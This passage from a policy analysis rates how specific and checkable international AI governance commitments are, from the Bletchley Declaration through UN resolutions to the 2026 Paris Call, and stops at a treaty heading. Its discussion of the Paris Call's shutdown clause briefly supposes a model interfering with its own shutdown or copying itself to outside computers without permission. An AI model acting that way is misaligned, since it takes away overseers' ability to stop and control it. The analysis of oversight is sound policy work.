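Ranking the sentences by their verbs gives the opposite result. The New Delhi pledge is high binding because "will promote" is on the list of strong verbs. The more specific sentence uses "task", which is on neither list. But "develop a roadmap or the equivalent" is low binding, and a workplan looks similar to a roadmap, so this sentence probably gets the lower rating.

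The workplan sentence has all five parts of specificity: an action, an object, a quantity (one), a deadline and an actor, though the word "relevant" makes the actor slightly vague. Whether anyone could check it depended on the plan being published, and the sentence contains nothing about publication. The G7 (2025) did publish the plan, two months early. The New Delhi pledge has an actor, but its actions are so broad that nearly anything a foreign ministry does about AI would count as fulfilling it.

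### From codes to a compliance score

Toronto can't score every commitment, so its coders select some for importance and for balance across subjects. They may also consider whether members can act within a year and whether reliable information is available. The last criterion tends to exclude promises that nobody can check.

The dated workplan was not among the 20 Kananaskis commitments that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored, so it does not count toward the summit's average. The average does include a vaguer promise from the same part of the statement, to "adopt AI to help build secure, resilient, and affordable energy systems".

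For each selected commitment, coders write a rule that defines success, then give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. To get a percentage, they add one to the average score and divide by two. A score of 50 percent can therefore mean that every member partially complied, or that half complied fully and half didn't comply at all.

The rule for New Delhi gave +1 to any member that acted to promote both international cooperation and discussions on AI governance. Raina and Batra defined "promote" to include renewing old efforts, so a member needed no new initiative, and all 20 members got full marks. The rule was generous because the declaration's wording made it difficult to write one that was both demanding and fair.

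Two of the manual's general rules affect any comparison of specific and vague commitments. A member that had already done everything the commitment requires gets +1, provided it doesn't reverse course. If coders search thoroughly and find no evidence either way, they give −1. A government that kept a promise but left no evidence coders could find therefore gets the same score as one that broke it, so compliance scores partly measure how visible compliance is.

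### Coding provisions and themes

Other researchers have divided AI texts differently, and their choice of unit largely determines what they can find. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied national rather than international texts from 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer of frontier AI. They recorded individual provisions on four subjects: assessment of severe risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a jurisdiction had nothing on a subject. Toronto's method doesn't record absences, so its lists can't show what participants at a summit failed to promise.

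Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. About three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy documents.

That last result gives weak support to Raustiala's idea that governments accept more substance when they give up legal force. In these jurisdictions, one kind of precision, precision in definitions, appeared mainly in texts without legal force. The support is weak because a strategy document can define general-purpose AI very carefully without requiring anything of anyone who builds it.

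Golpayegani and colleagues coded themes, rather than duties, in 13 AI documents from international bodies, dated 2018 to 2025. Eight of the documents came from the EU. A legal researcher read six of the 13 and marked every concept that seemed important, 75 in all. A program called BERTopic then searched all 13 for recurring topics. Together the two methods produced 157 concepts, which the team grouped into ten themes. Later EU documents dealt less with ethical principles and more with enforcement and compliance.

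A list of themes shows what a text discusses, but not how firmly or precisely. "Transparency" counts as a theme whether the text requires companies to publish something or only praises openness. Of the six documents that the researcher coded by hand, the Council of Europe treaty had the fewest concepts, at 30, compared with 39 for the OECD's non-binding recommendation. The lower count doesn't show that the treaty has less substance. Golpayegani and colleagues also warn that international bodies use shared terms such as "trustworthy" AI to express different values, so texts with the same theme may still disagree.

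### Whether two coders agree

One person coded those six documents by hand, and another lawyer might have marked different concepts. Researchers usually check for this by having two people code the same text separately and comparing the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can be misleading because two people will agree fairly often by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

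Suppose two coders each sort the same 100 sentences into specific and vague. They agree on 80 percent of them, calling 20 specific and 60 vague. They disagree about the other 20, with each coder calling a different ten specific.

Each coder has called 30 percent of the sentences specific and 70 percent vague. If they had done this at random, both would have said "specific" 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "vague" 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Luck alone would produce 58 percent agreement. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond luck, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond luck:

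kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There is no official pass mark, but many researchers would want a kappa above 0.52 before basing a statistical claim on the codes.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare features, and deadlines are rare in many declarations. Suppose two coders each find a deadline in ten of 100 sentences, but never in the same sentence. They still agree on 80 percent of the sentences, because both marked those as undated. If each had picked ten sentences at random, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent, so kappa is about −0.11.

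A high kappa doesn't make a coding scheme sensible. Two coders who follow Toronto's rule on the Sustainable Development Goals will both record that the New Delhi promise to use AI for those goals has a deadline. Researchers can use kappa to find unclear instructions, and the instructions for the verb "agree" would be good ones to check first.

### Automated rating

Hand coding is slow, and a program that could rate specificity would let researchers cover every declaration since 2018 in an afternoon. BERTopic isn't suited to this because it groups sentences by subject. It would probably put "we will publish test results by March" with "we value the publication of test results".

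A simple search for numbers and dates does better, but it also picks up irrelevant ones. It would flag the New Delhi paragraph for containing "2019", the year of an old set of principles.

The more promising method is a classifier, a program that learns from examples that people have labelled. Climate researchers have built some. One version of ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate text, sorts paragraphs from company reports into specific and non-specific. Such a classifier would need fresh testing before anyone used it on AI declarations, because specific climate text is full of figures in tonnes and target years. A specific AI commitment, such as a promise to give a named institute access to a model before release, may contain no number.

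A program that looks for deadlines should be judged by the share of its flags that are correct and the share of real deadlines it finds. Accuracy alone can mislead when few sentences contain deadlines. If 50 of 1,000 sentences contain one, a program that never finds a deadline is still 95 percent accurate. A program that flags 60 sentences, 40 of them correctly, is 97 percent accurate, but only 67 percent of its flags are correct, and it finds 80 percent of the deadlines.

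Large language models don't need the training that human coders do, because a researcher can give a model the coding manual and a declaration. Researchers still need to test the model's ratings against those of human coders, and using a model doesn't resolve contradictions in the manual. If the manual has conflicting rules for rating "agree", the model has to apply one of them, as a student would, and it may apply a different one next time.

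### A scale of checking

Checkability depends partly on who will look and what they will be able to see, but Toronto's three catalysts for monitoring record only whether a promise of monitoring exists. Members who say they will monitor themselves get a 1, and so do members who ask an international organisation to do it. A graded scale keeps such cases apart:

| Level | Who checks, and with what evidence | Example |
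|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody in particular | The New Delhi pledge as written |
| 1 | The signatory reports on itself in its own words | A company's blog post about its safety tests |
| 2 | The signatory reports on itself in a common format | The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code |
| 3 | An outsider judges from public evidence | Toronto's compliance reports |
| 4 | An outsider gets access that the signatory has agreed to | A government institute that tests a model before release |
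| 5 | An inspector can choose what to examine and when | Port inspections of oil tankers |

The important step is from level 3 to level 4. Up to level 3, everyone relies on what the signatory chooses to publish or what journalists find out. At level 4, an outsider sees something the public can't, though the signatory still decides what to show. Only an inspector at level 5 can look for what a signatory would rather hide. For AI, that might mean entering data centres, examining records of training runs or interviewing staff.

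The level of checking should match what a commitment needs, so a higher level isn't always better. Level 3 is enough for the workplan, since anyone can see whether ministers published one. The invented promise of 500 staff hours on confidential tests needs at least level 4, because only someone with access to the timesheets could confirm it.

The scale measures access, which doesn't guarantee that an evaluation's findings will have consequences. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without any power to act on its findings. Even if such a body examined a model thoroughly and concluded that it was dangerous, it could only write a report.

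## What the summit declarations of governments contain

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued six prominent joint declarations on AI. The texts differ in length and subject, but a reader can ask the same questions of each: who promises to do what, how much and by when, who will check, and which hedges apply.

The table shows the answers to these questions for one central promise from each text. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers signed separate texts there. The Call for Control consists mainly of requests, so its row covers a request instead of a promise.

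| Text | What | Who | How much | By when | Who checks | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Support a network of research on frontier AI safety | "We" | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody | None |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Promote cooperation on safety research and share best practices | "We" | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody | "strive to" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals | Ministers, with companies and researchers | Not stated | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | Nobody | "plan to", "with the ambition of" |
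| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | Keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information | "We" | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | Foster shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity | "We" | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody | "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Call for Control, Sept 2026 | Test models before release (a request) | AI companies | Not stated | Not stated | External experts | None |
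| Paris Call, Nov 2026 | Build mechanisms to shut down models | Developers | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody | "within their control" |

None of these promises has a quantity, and only one has a deadline.

The number of firm promises also varies. A sentence counts here as a firm promise if it says that the signatories, or a named group of them, "will", "commit", "agree" or "resolve" to do something. Softer verbs such as "plan", "aim" and "seek" don't count. By this rule, the Bletchley Declaration has four firm promises, the Seoul Declaration one, the Seoul Ministerial Statement five, the 2025 Paris statement two and the Paris Call ten. These counts are original to this report. Splitting sentences at "and", as Toronto's coders do, would give higher counts.

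### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories resolved to work together to ensure that AI is safe, cooperate more closely on the risks of frontier AI, support an international network of safety research, and sustain a global dialogue while continuing research. These are all promises to cooperate, study or talk, so a government could hardly break them unless it stopped doing these things altogether.

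In the second promise, governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The words "as appropriate" leave only the acting to their discretion. The only date is in the last line, where they "look forward to meeting again in 2024". Anyone could check that statement, though it isn't quite a promise, and they did meet in Seoul in May of that year.

The declaration's main achievement was a shared description of the danger. The United States and China both accepted that frontier AI has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK also used the summit to launch an AI safety institute, which the declaration doesn't mention. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, treats practical results like this as the real purpose of the summits. On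 that view, a reader who looks only at the declarations will underrate the summits.

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' one firm promise was to include a wide range of people and organisations in conversations about AI governance. An annex on safety science is even weaker. In it, the leaders "express our shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding, and list what those steps "may include".

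The same annex contains a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. Governments set up such a network despite the soft wording. The Paris Call refers to it by its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The ministers made their firmest promises about goals that hardly any government would oppose. They were "committed" to supporting an environment for AI innovation, making AI resources more available, promoting AI education, and supporting advances in the technology. They also firmly promised to work together on future reports about AI risk. None of the four uses of "committed" appears under the safety heading, where the ministers "recognize our role" in managing risks, "plan" to share test data "as appropriate", and "aim" for their institutes' work to be compatible.

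The ministers' most specific promise on safety comes near the end. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This promise has an actor, an action, an object and a deadline, and the thresholds were supposed to add a quantity later.

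The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* includes the line "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks", but the ministers themselves said they "plan" to deliver a set of proposals to consider.

The closing statement of the French summit in February 2025 doesn't mention thresholds, although the deadline was meant to get proposals into it. Governments may have exchanged proposals in private, but in September 2026 the Call for Control still referred to thresholds that states would have to agree on.

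Of the promises governments made at Seoul, they kept a soft one with no date and have little to show for a more specific one with a deadline. This doesn't show that the deadline did harm, because agreeing on how dangerous a model may be is much harder than connecting institutes that governments were already creating. Two promises are too few to separate the effect of wording from the effect of ambition.

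### Paris 2025 and New Delhi

The 2025 Paris statement has more signatories and contains less about risk. Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They also reaffirmed a commitment, made by UN members in the Global Digital Compact five months earlier, to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI.

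Much of the rest records things that had already happened. The first item under "To deliver on these priorities" is that some members had launched a platform for AI in the public interest. The second is that participants had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". The platform may turn out to matter more than either of the firm promises, but it isn't a commitment, because its founders had already launched it.

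Critics said the Paris summit statement lacked substance. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a leaked version as "a vague, fluffy document bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions". An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) contrasts the "hazy goals" of the 799-word statement with the testing promises companies made at the earlier summits.

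One argument for vague wording is that it attracts more signatories. China and India signed the vaguely worded Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement didn't regulate anything, but JD Vance, the US vice president, complained at the summit about "excessive regulation" of AI.

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, 2026). DFRLab counts 89 endorsing countries and international organisations, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives more than 90.

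CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, found that "voluntary" appears 15 times in this declaration, more often than any other word except "AI". The declaration calls its seven pillars "chakras", and CeSIA titled its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). According to CeSIA, the signatories specified for each pillar that the initiatives were voluntary and had no legal force.

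The passage on access to AI combines several of these qualifications. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI "as a voluntary and non-binding" framework. In the version from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the sentence ends with "while respecting national laws". Taking note of a voluntary charter doesn't commit a government to anything, so the last phrase adds little protection.

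A summit declaration isn't legally binding, so stating in it that participation is optional has only a political effect. It makes it harder for critics to accuse a government of breaking its word.

A strong verb doesn't make a commitment much easier to check either. The signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty. "Will" is on Toronto's list of strong verbs, but it is hard to imagine evidence that a government had failed to work towards shared understanding. A draft from the Council of the European Union (2026) also leaves the substance for later. Its signatories "look forward to continued cooperation for translating these aspirations into concrete actions".

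CeSIA partly blames the Trump administration, whose representative in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, said that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. If that explanation is right, the host could not have secured firm commitments without losing American support.

DFRLab found that the declaration made no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards or a shared research agenda. It also found no mention of the UN's scientific panel or its global dialogue, although many of the same governments had promised both in Paris. India's technology minister announced that the summit had produced more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, according to NewsX (2026), but these did not concern how anyone would develop or test AI.

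Hickok and colleagues point out that the summit series has no permanent secretariat and no system for tracking progress from one summit to the next. Each host writes a new text on the themes it prefers, and nobody is responsible for reporting what became of the last one. The series therefore scores 0 on the 0-to-5 scale of checking.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for much more than any earlier summit had. According to Stanciuc, they made requests to three groups:

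- AI companies should test models before release and let qualified external experts assess them, with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region get access to expertise.
- UN members should consider creating an international body that would write standards, check that they are followed, and call governments together when models pass agreed thresholds of capability.

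An external expert with good access would reach level 4 on the scale of checking. A body that verifies compliance might reach level 5 if its staff could choose what to inspect. None of the other five declarations has checking provisions as strong as these.

These are only requests, though. The signatories didn't promise to require testing in their own countries, and they asked UN members only to "consider" the international body. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India didn't sign, so most leading developers are based in countries that aren't signatories. France's absence was in the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

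A government gives up little by demanding that companies in another country test their models. But the call may have helped set the agenda, since the signatories of the Paris Call cited it seven weeks later as groundwork for their own text.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

France, Japan and the United Kingdom are among the nine governments on the latest official list for the Paris Call, the Dutch one, although none of them had signed the September call. These are the text's ten firm promises:

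| Who | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Establish a framework for cooperation | Almost everything, apart from the promises below |
| Policymakers, researchers and developers | Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Who leads the work, and when it ends |
| All signatories | Reinforce technical cooperation | What would count as success |
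| All signatories | Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | What is "non-sensitive", and who runs the repository |
| All signatories | Ensure strict compliance with national safety standards, with independent evaluation | What happens in a country without such standards |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation | When evaluation is "appropriate" |
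| Developers | Implement mechanisms to shut down models | When to use them |
| Developers | Work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | When the structure has to exist |
| Policymakers, researchers and developers | Share information, report incidents and build early warning systems | Which incidents, and how quickly |
| Policymakers | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | When the channels have to open |

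Some of these promises are among the most concrete in the six texts. The best example is the shutdown clause, in which developers promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down any model operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or in use only inside the company. Covering these stages matters because a model can cause harm before its release, and no promise in the earlier texts singles out what companies do internally.

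But the clause contains no test for an adequate mechanism. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch them off, and might argue that this is enough. An outsider would want to know how long a shutdown takes, who can order one, whether it would work if the model interfered, and when the company last practised it, but the text doesn't require anyone to publish this information.

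The words "within their control" also create a large exception. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, which lets other people run copies that the developer can't shut down. Elsewhere in the text, developers acknowledge the risk from people removing such models' safeguards, but they don't promise to do anything about it.

The Paris Call also has no rule about when to stop a model. It sets no shared risk limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), such as an agreement to halt training if a model showed that it could copy itself to outside computers without permission. A company could keep this promise in full by building a working off switch, even if it never used it.

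Part of the promise to publish evaluation findings would be easy to check. Anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists and whether its reports share a format. Missing findings will be harder to detect, because the organisation that ran an evaluation decides which findings are sensitive, and a finding that a model is dangerous could be both embarrassing and unsafe to publish. The list of what the repository "could" include, from testing protocols to stress test results, is only a suggestion.

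The commitment to outside evaluation is the most heavily hedged. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices weakens the promise most because it ties it to what companies already do. A company that gives evaluators a week of limited access today can do the same next year and still be consistent with its existing practice.

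In another clause, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with the safety standards of national authorities, under official oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This seems to go further because it is not qualified by "where appropriate", but it covers only standards that a national authority has set or recognised. The clause has nothing to apply to where no such standards exist, and companies probably have to follow any strict standards anyway.

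In the third part of the Paris Call, policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the details they only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". A specific version might require developers to report any loss of control to a named agency within 72 hours.

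The promise to provide whistleblower channels is the easiest to check, at least superficially. Each of the nine governments has to offer a secure and confidential way for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A journalist could ask all nine for details. It would take longer to learn whether the channels protect the people who use them. The promise also has no deadline, so a government that has done nothing can say it is still working on it.

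### Whether the Paris Call is worth having

CeSIA considers the Paris Call unenforceable. In February it had called for shared red lines for AI and an international body that could verify them, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Paris Call fails by that standard because it has no red lines and no inspectors.

The signatories argue that the risks of AI are urgent and require cooperation. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" and that about 50 participants had shared this assessment. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists his priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The text of the agreement also includes the argument that no state, company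 or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It presents the agreement as a foundation, which implies that more detail will follow.

Macron's summary is firmer than what he signed. He spoke of evaluating the risks of the most advanced models independently and publicly, but the developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and to publish only findings that are not sensitive. The British press release about Seoul similarly changed "plan" to "commit". Hosts have an interest in making an agreement sound strong, so it is worth comparing their announcements with the text.

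OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed up to specific actions alongside governments, which is more than the signatories of the 2025 Paris statement or the New Delhi Declaration did. But an outsider could confirm only a few of those actions, and none has a deadline. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the talks.

### The G7's growing list

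The G7 has a longer record on AI than the AI summits do. Kirton counts the AI commitments that G7 leaders made at each annual summit, which rose from 24 in 2018 to 47 in 2025, with none in 2020 or 2022. The table also shows how many had a deadline, meaning a date by which members or their ministers must do something. The deadline counts are not Kirton's. They are based on the sentences he lists, which cover 23 of the 24 commitments from 2018.

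| Summit | AI commitments | With a deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 0 | "Foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency" |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | 0 | "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 0 | "aim to rally all partners" around a "human centric approach" |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | 1 | Set up the Hiroshima process for discussions "by the end of this year" |
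| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | 0 | "We will enhance our regular consultations" |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 47 | 1 | "We will power AI now and into the future" |

Between 2023 and 2025, the total number of commitments grew almost eightfold, while the number of deadlines stayed at one. A higher total would show greater specificity only if each new commitment were at least as precise as the old ones. The Kananaskis commitment in the table has no identifiable content, but it counts as much as the dated workplan on AI and energy from the same statement.

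Repetition also raises the count. At Apulia, the G7 leaders promised an action plan on AI in the workplace, promised it again later in the same document, and asked their labour ministers to develop it, which counts as three commitments. At Kananaskis, they promised a blueprint to help small businesses adopt AI, promised again in an annex to deliver it, and added two sentences on what it would contain, which counts as four. International exchanges of people with AI skills account for another four. Without the annex, the total would be much lower, but the governments would have nearly as much work to do.

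The subject of the G7's commitments has also changed. Kirton classifies 21 of the 24 commitments from Charlevoix as dealing with AI's risks, but only eight of the 47 from Kananaskis. Most of the Kananaskis commitments are about getting businesses and governments to use AI. The number dealing with risks fell while the total nearly doubled, so the larger total doesn't show that the G7 was doing more about safety.

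The Kananaskis list is more specific than the Charlevoix one in that it includes products whose existence anyone can check, such as a blueprint, a toolkit, a catalogue of software and a workplan. Many of the Charlevoix commitments are to "promote", "support" or "encourage" something. Kirton reports high compliance with the few AI commitments that Toronto has assessed, but none of those commitments is from the 2024 or 2025 lists.

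### What has become more specific since Bletchley

The six declarations have become clearer over time about who is making each promise. The Bletchley Declaration and the two Seoul texts attribute nearly all their promises to "we". The Paris Call assigns three promises specifically to developers and one to policymakers, so a critic would know whom to ask about a missing whistleblower channel. Its other six promises are still assigned to everybody.

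The actions in the declarations became more concrete between Bletchley and Seoul, where ministers planned to work on testing guidelines and risk thresholds. They became vaguer in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi, but those in the two texts from late 2026 are the most concrete yet. The verbs similarly weakened and then strengthened, from "resolve" at Bletchley to "take note of" in New Delhi to "commit" in the Paris Call.

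The declarations still contain no agreed quantities. The thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul would have been the first, but the signatories of the later texts have not agreed on any. Governments have also moved backwards on deadlines. The Seoul ministers set one for their proposals on severe risk, while the Paris Call has none, even though it contains twice as many firm promises.

Checking has improved more in the text of declarations than in practice. The Call for Control proposes a body to verify compliance, and the Paris Call promises independent evaluation. Both kinds of checks apply to AI companies and their models. No declaration assigns anyone to check whether the governments themselves kept their promises.

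Hedges have changed more in kind than in number. The Bletchley Declaration uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, and the Paris Call only twice. But both uses in the Paris Call qualify the promise that would expose companies most, and other phrases, such as "non-sensitive" and "within their control", also serve as hedges.

The vaguest of the AI declarations came in the middle of the series, so they do not follow the pattern of the ozone agreements. The signatories also changed each time, and the Paris Call may be more detailed because only nine governments signed it. They agreed on shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels, whereas the roughly 90 countries and organisations in New Delhi agreed on very little. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only two of the six that both the United States and China have accepted, and governments did not arrange in either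 for anyone to check what they did next.

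## What UN resolutions and the AI treaty contain

The UN General Assembly and the Council of Europe have permanent staff and settled drafting habits, whereas each summit host starts more or less from scratch. The Council of Europe can also produce treaties. As one might expect, both institutions' AI texts are more specific than the summit declarations in one respect, because they contain dates, headcounts and named bodies. But nearly all of these details concern meetings and reports, and hardly any concern how people develop or use AI.

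### How a resolution is built

A General Assembly resolution is grammatically one long sentence whose subject is "The General Assembly". It opens with a preamble, a series of clauses that begin with words such as "recalling" or "recognizing". These clauses give background and do not call for any action. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, each beginning with a present-tense verb such as "decides" or "encourages". Readers who want to find commitments can skip to the verbs in the operative paragraphs.

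The table ranks the usual verbs from strongest to weakest, with examples from the AI resolutions of March 2024, July 2024 and August 2025. Diplomats might dispute the order of the middle verbs.

| Verb | Usually addressed to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Decides", "establishes" | The UN's own bodies | Establish a scientific panel of 40 members (2025) |
| "Requests" | The Secretary-General | Report on developing countries' difficulties with AI (July 2024) |
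| "Urges", "calls upon" | Member states | Stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law (March 2024) |
| "Encourages", "invites" | States, companies and others | Counteract algorithmic bias (July 2024) |
| "Recognizes", "stresses", "looks forward to" | Nobody | Data is fundamental to AI (March 2024) |

The Assembly uses its strongest verbs when addressing bodies and officials it has authority over. The UN Charter lets it create subsidiary bodies and assign work to the Secretary-General, but it can only make recommendations to states.

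"Resolves" is hard to rank. In both 2024 resolutions, the Assembly "resolves to bridge" the AI divides between and within countries, which sounds like a decision but doesn't give anyone a task.

### The resolutions of March and July 2024

The United States introduced the March resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Its strongest statement about conduct is in the fifth operative paragraph, which calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be operated without breaking human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to human rights.

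This is a request to stop doing something, which is rare in AI declarations. But the Assembly didn't define "undue" or appoint anyone to decide which systems qualify, so a government that uses face recognition to follow its critics could say that its own lawyers consider the system lawful.

Most of the material on safety is in the next paragraph, which has 17 sub-items. The Assembly "encourages" states to promote safe AI "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities and circumstances, including by "encouraging effective measures" to test systems before deployment. Another sub-item concerns labels for AI-generated content, "where technically feasible and appropriate". The drafters used "appropriate" as a hedge six times in this paragraph.

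The first seven operative paragraphs set no deadline for any of this, but a Toronto coder might still record one because the Assembly mentions the Sustainable Development Goals.

China led the July resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which aims to help developing countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Eleven of its 15 operative paragraphs begin with "calls upon" or "encourages". The Assembly encourages countries and companies to increase financing for this work but gives no sum, so any increase, however small, would meet the request.

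The only deadline is in the last paragraph, where the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face, with recommendations, at the session that opened in September 2025. This request has all five parts of specificity, and anyone can check whether the report exists. It is the most specific request in a resolution about closing a global gap in technology, but it came with no new money, since the Assembly required the work to fit "within existing resources".

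### The Global Digital Compact and its two new bodies

The Global Digital Compact is a broad agreement on digital technology that the UN General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In its AI section, governments made general commitments about conduct, such as promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI. Their concrete decisions on AI were to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

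Governments then spent several months negotiating how the two bodies would work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The UN General Assembly set out the agreed terms in its resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which is by far the most specific of the UN's AI texts.

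The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The Assembly "requires" candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and it uses no verb this strong for states. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and produce one summary report a year.

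The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly scheduled a launch event for September 2025, a first meeting in Geneva in 2026 and a second in New York in 2027. At each meeting, the Panel presents its report, and two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. Participants don't have to negotiate a joint text, but the co-chairs of the second Dialogue have to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will inform the Assembly's review of the Compact.

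Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praise the two bodies for their ambition and design. The design is detailed, but the ambition is harder to see under the definition used here, because no government has to change what it does about AI. Only one of the twelve operative paragraphs contains a request about states' own actions, and it merely encourages them and other donors to support the two bodies, including with voluntary contributions.

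The Panel's powers are also narrow. It reviews existing research, and its reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Assembly gave it no right to examine models or demand data from companies, and did not ask it to check whether governments keep their promises. It could support work at level 3 of the checking scale by publishing better evidence.

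Even this resolution has gaps. The Assembly is supposed to appoint the Panel "in a time-bound manner", but the resolution sets no deadline. It also leaves open whether the two bodies will continue after the review of the Compact, which is due in the session that opens in September 2027.

### Where the dates and numbers are

Sorting the most specific clauses from the three resolutions by type makes the pattern fairly plain.

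| Clause | Type | Who acts | How much | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law (March 2024) | Conduct | Member states and others | Not stated | Not stated |
| Encourage testing for risks (March 2024) | Conduct | Member states and others | Not stated | Before deployment |
| Adopt measures against algorithmic bias (July 2024) | Conduct | Member states | Not stated | Not stated |
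| Report on developing countries' difficulties (July 2024) | Procedural | Secretary-General | One report | Session that opened in September 2025 |
| Assess the science of AI (August 2025) | Procedural | The Panel | One report | Every year |
| Hold the Dialogue (August 2025) | Procedural | Governments and others | Up to two days | Every year, from 2026 |

All three procedural clauses include a quantity and a date, but none of the conduct clauses includes either. The closest to a date is "prior to the deployment" of a system, which specifies when testing should happen but not when governments should start encouraging it.

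Part of this is unavoidable, because a meeting needs a date, while a commitment not to discriminate applies all the time. But governments can write precise rules about conduct when they want to, as they did for oil tankers. The Assembly also has less reason to write such rules, because it can't impose them on states.

The need for consensus could also matter. The Assembly adopted all three resolutions without a vote, so every government present would have had to at least tolerate a precise rule about AI. These explanations predict different things about a treaty. If lack of legal authority is the main problem, governments would be expected to be more precise about conduct in binding law.

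### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

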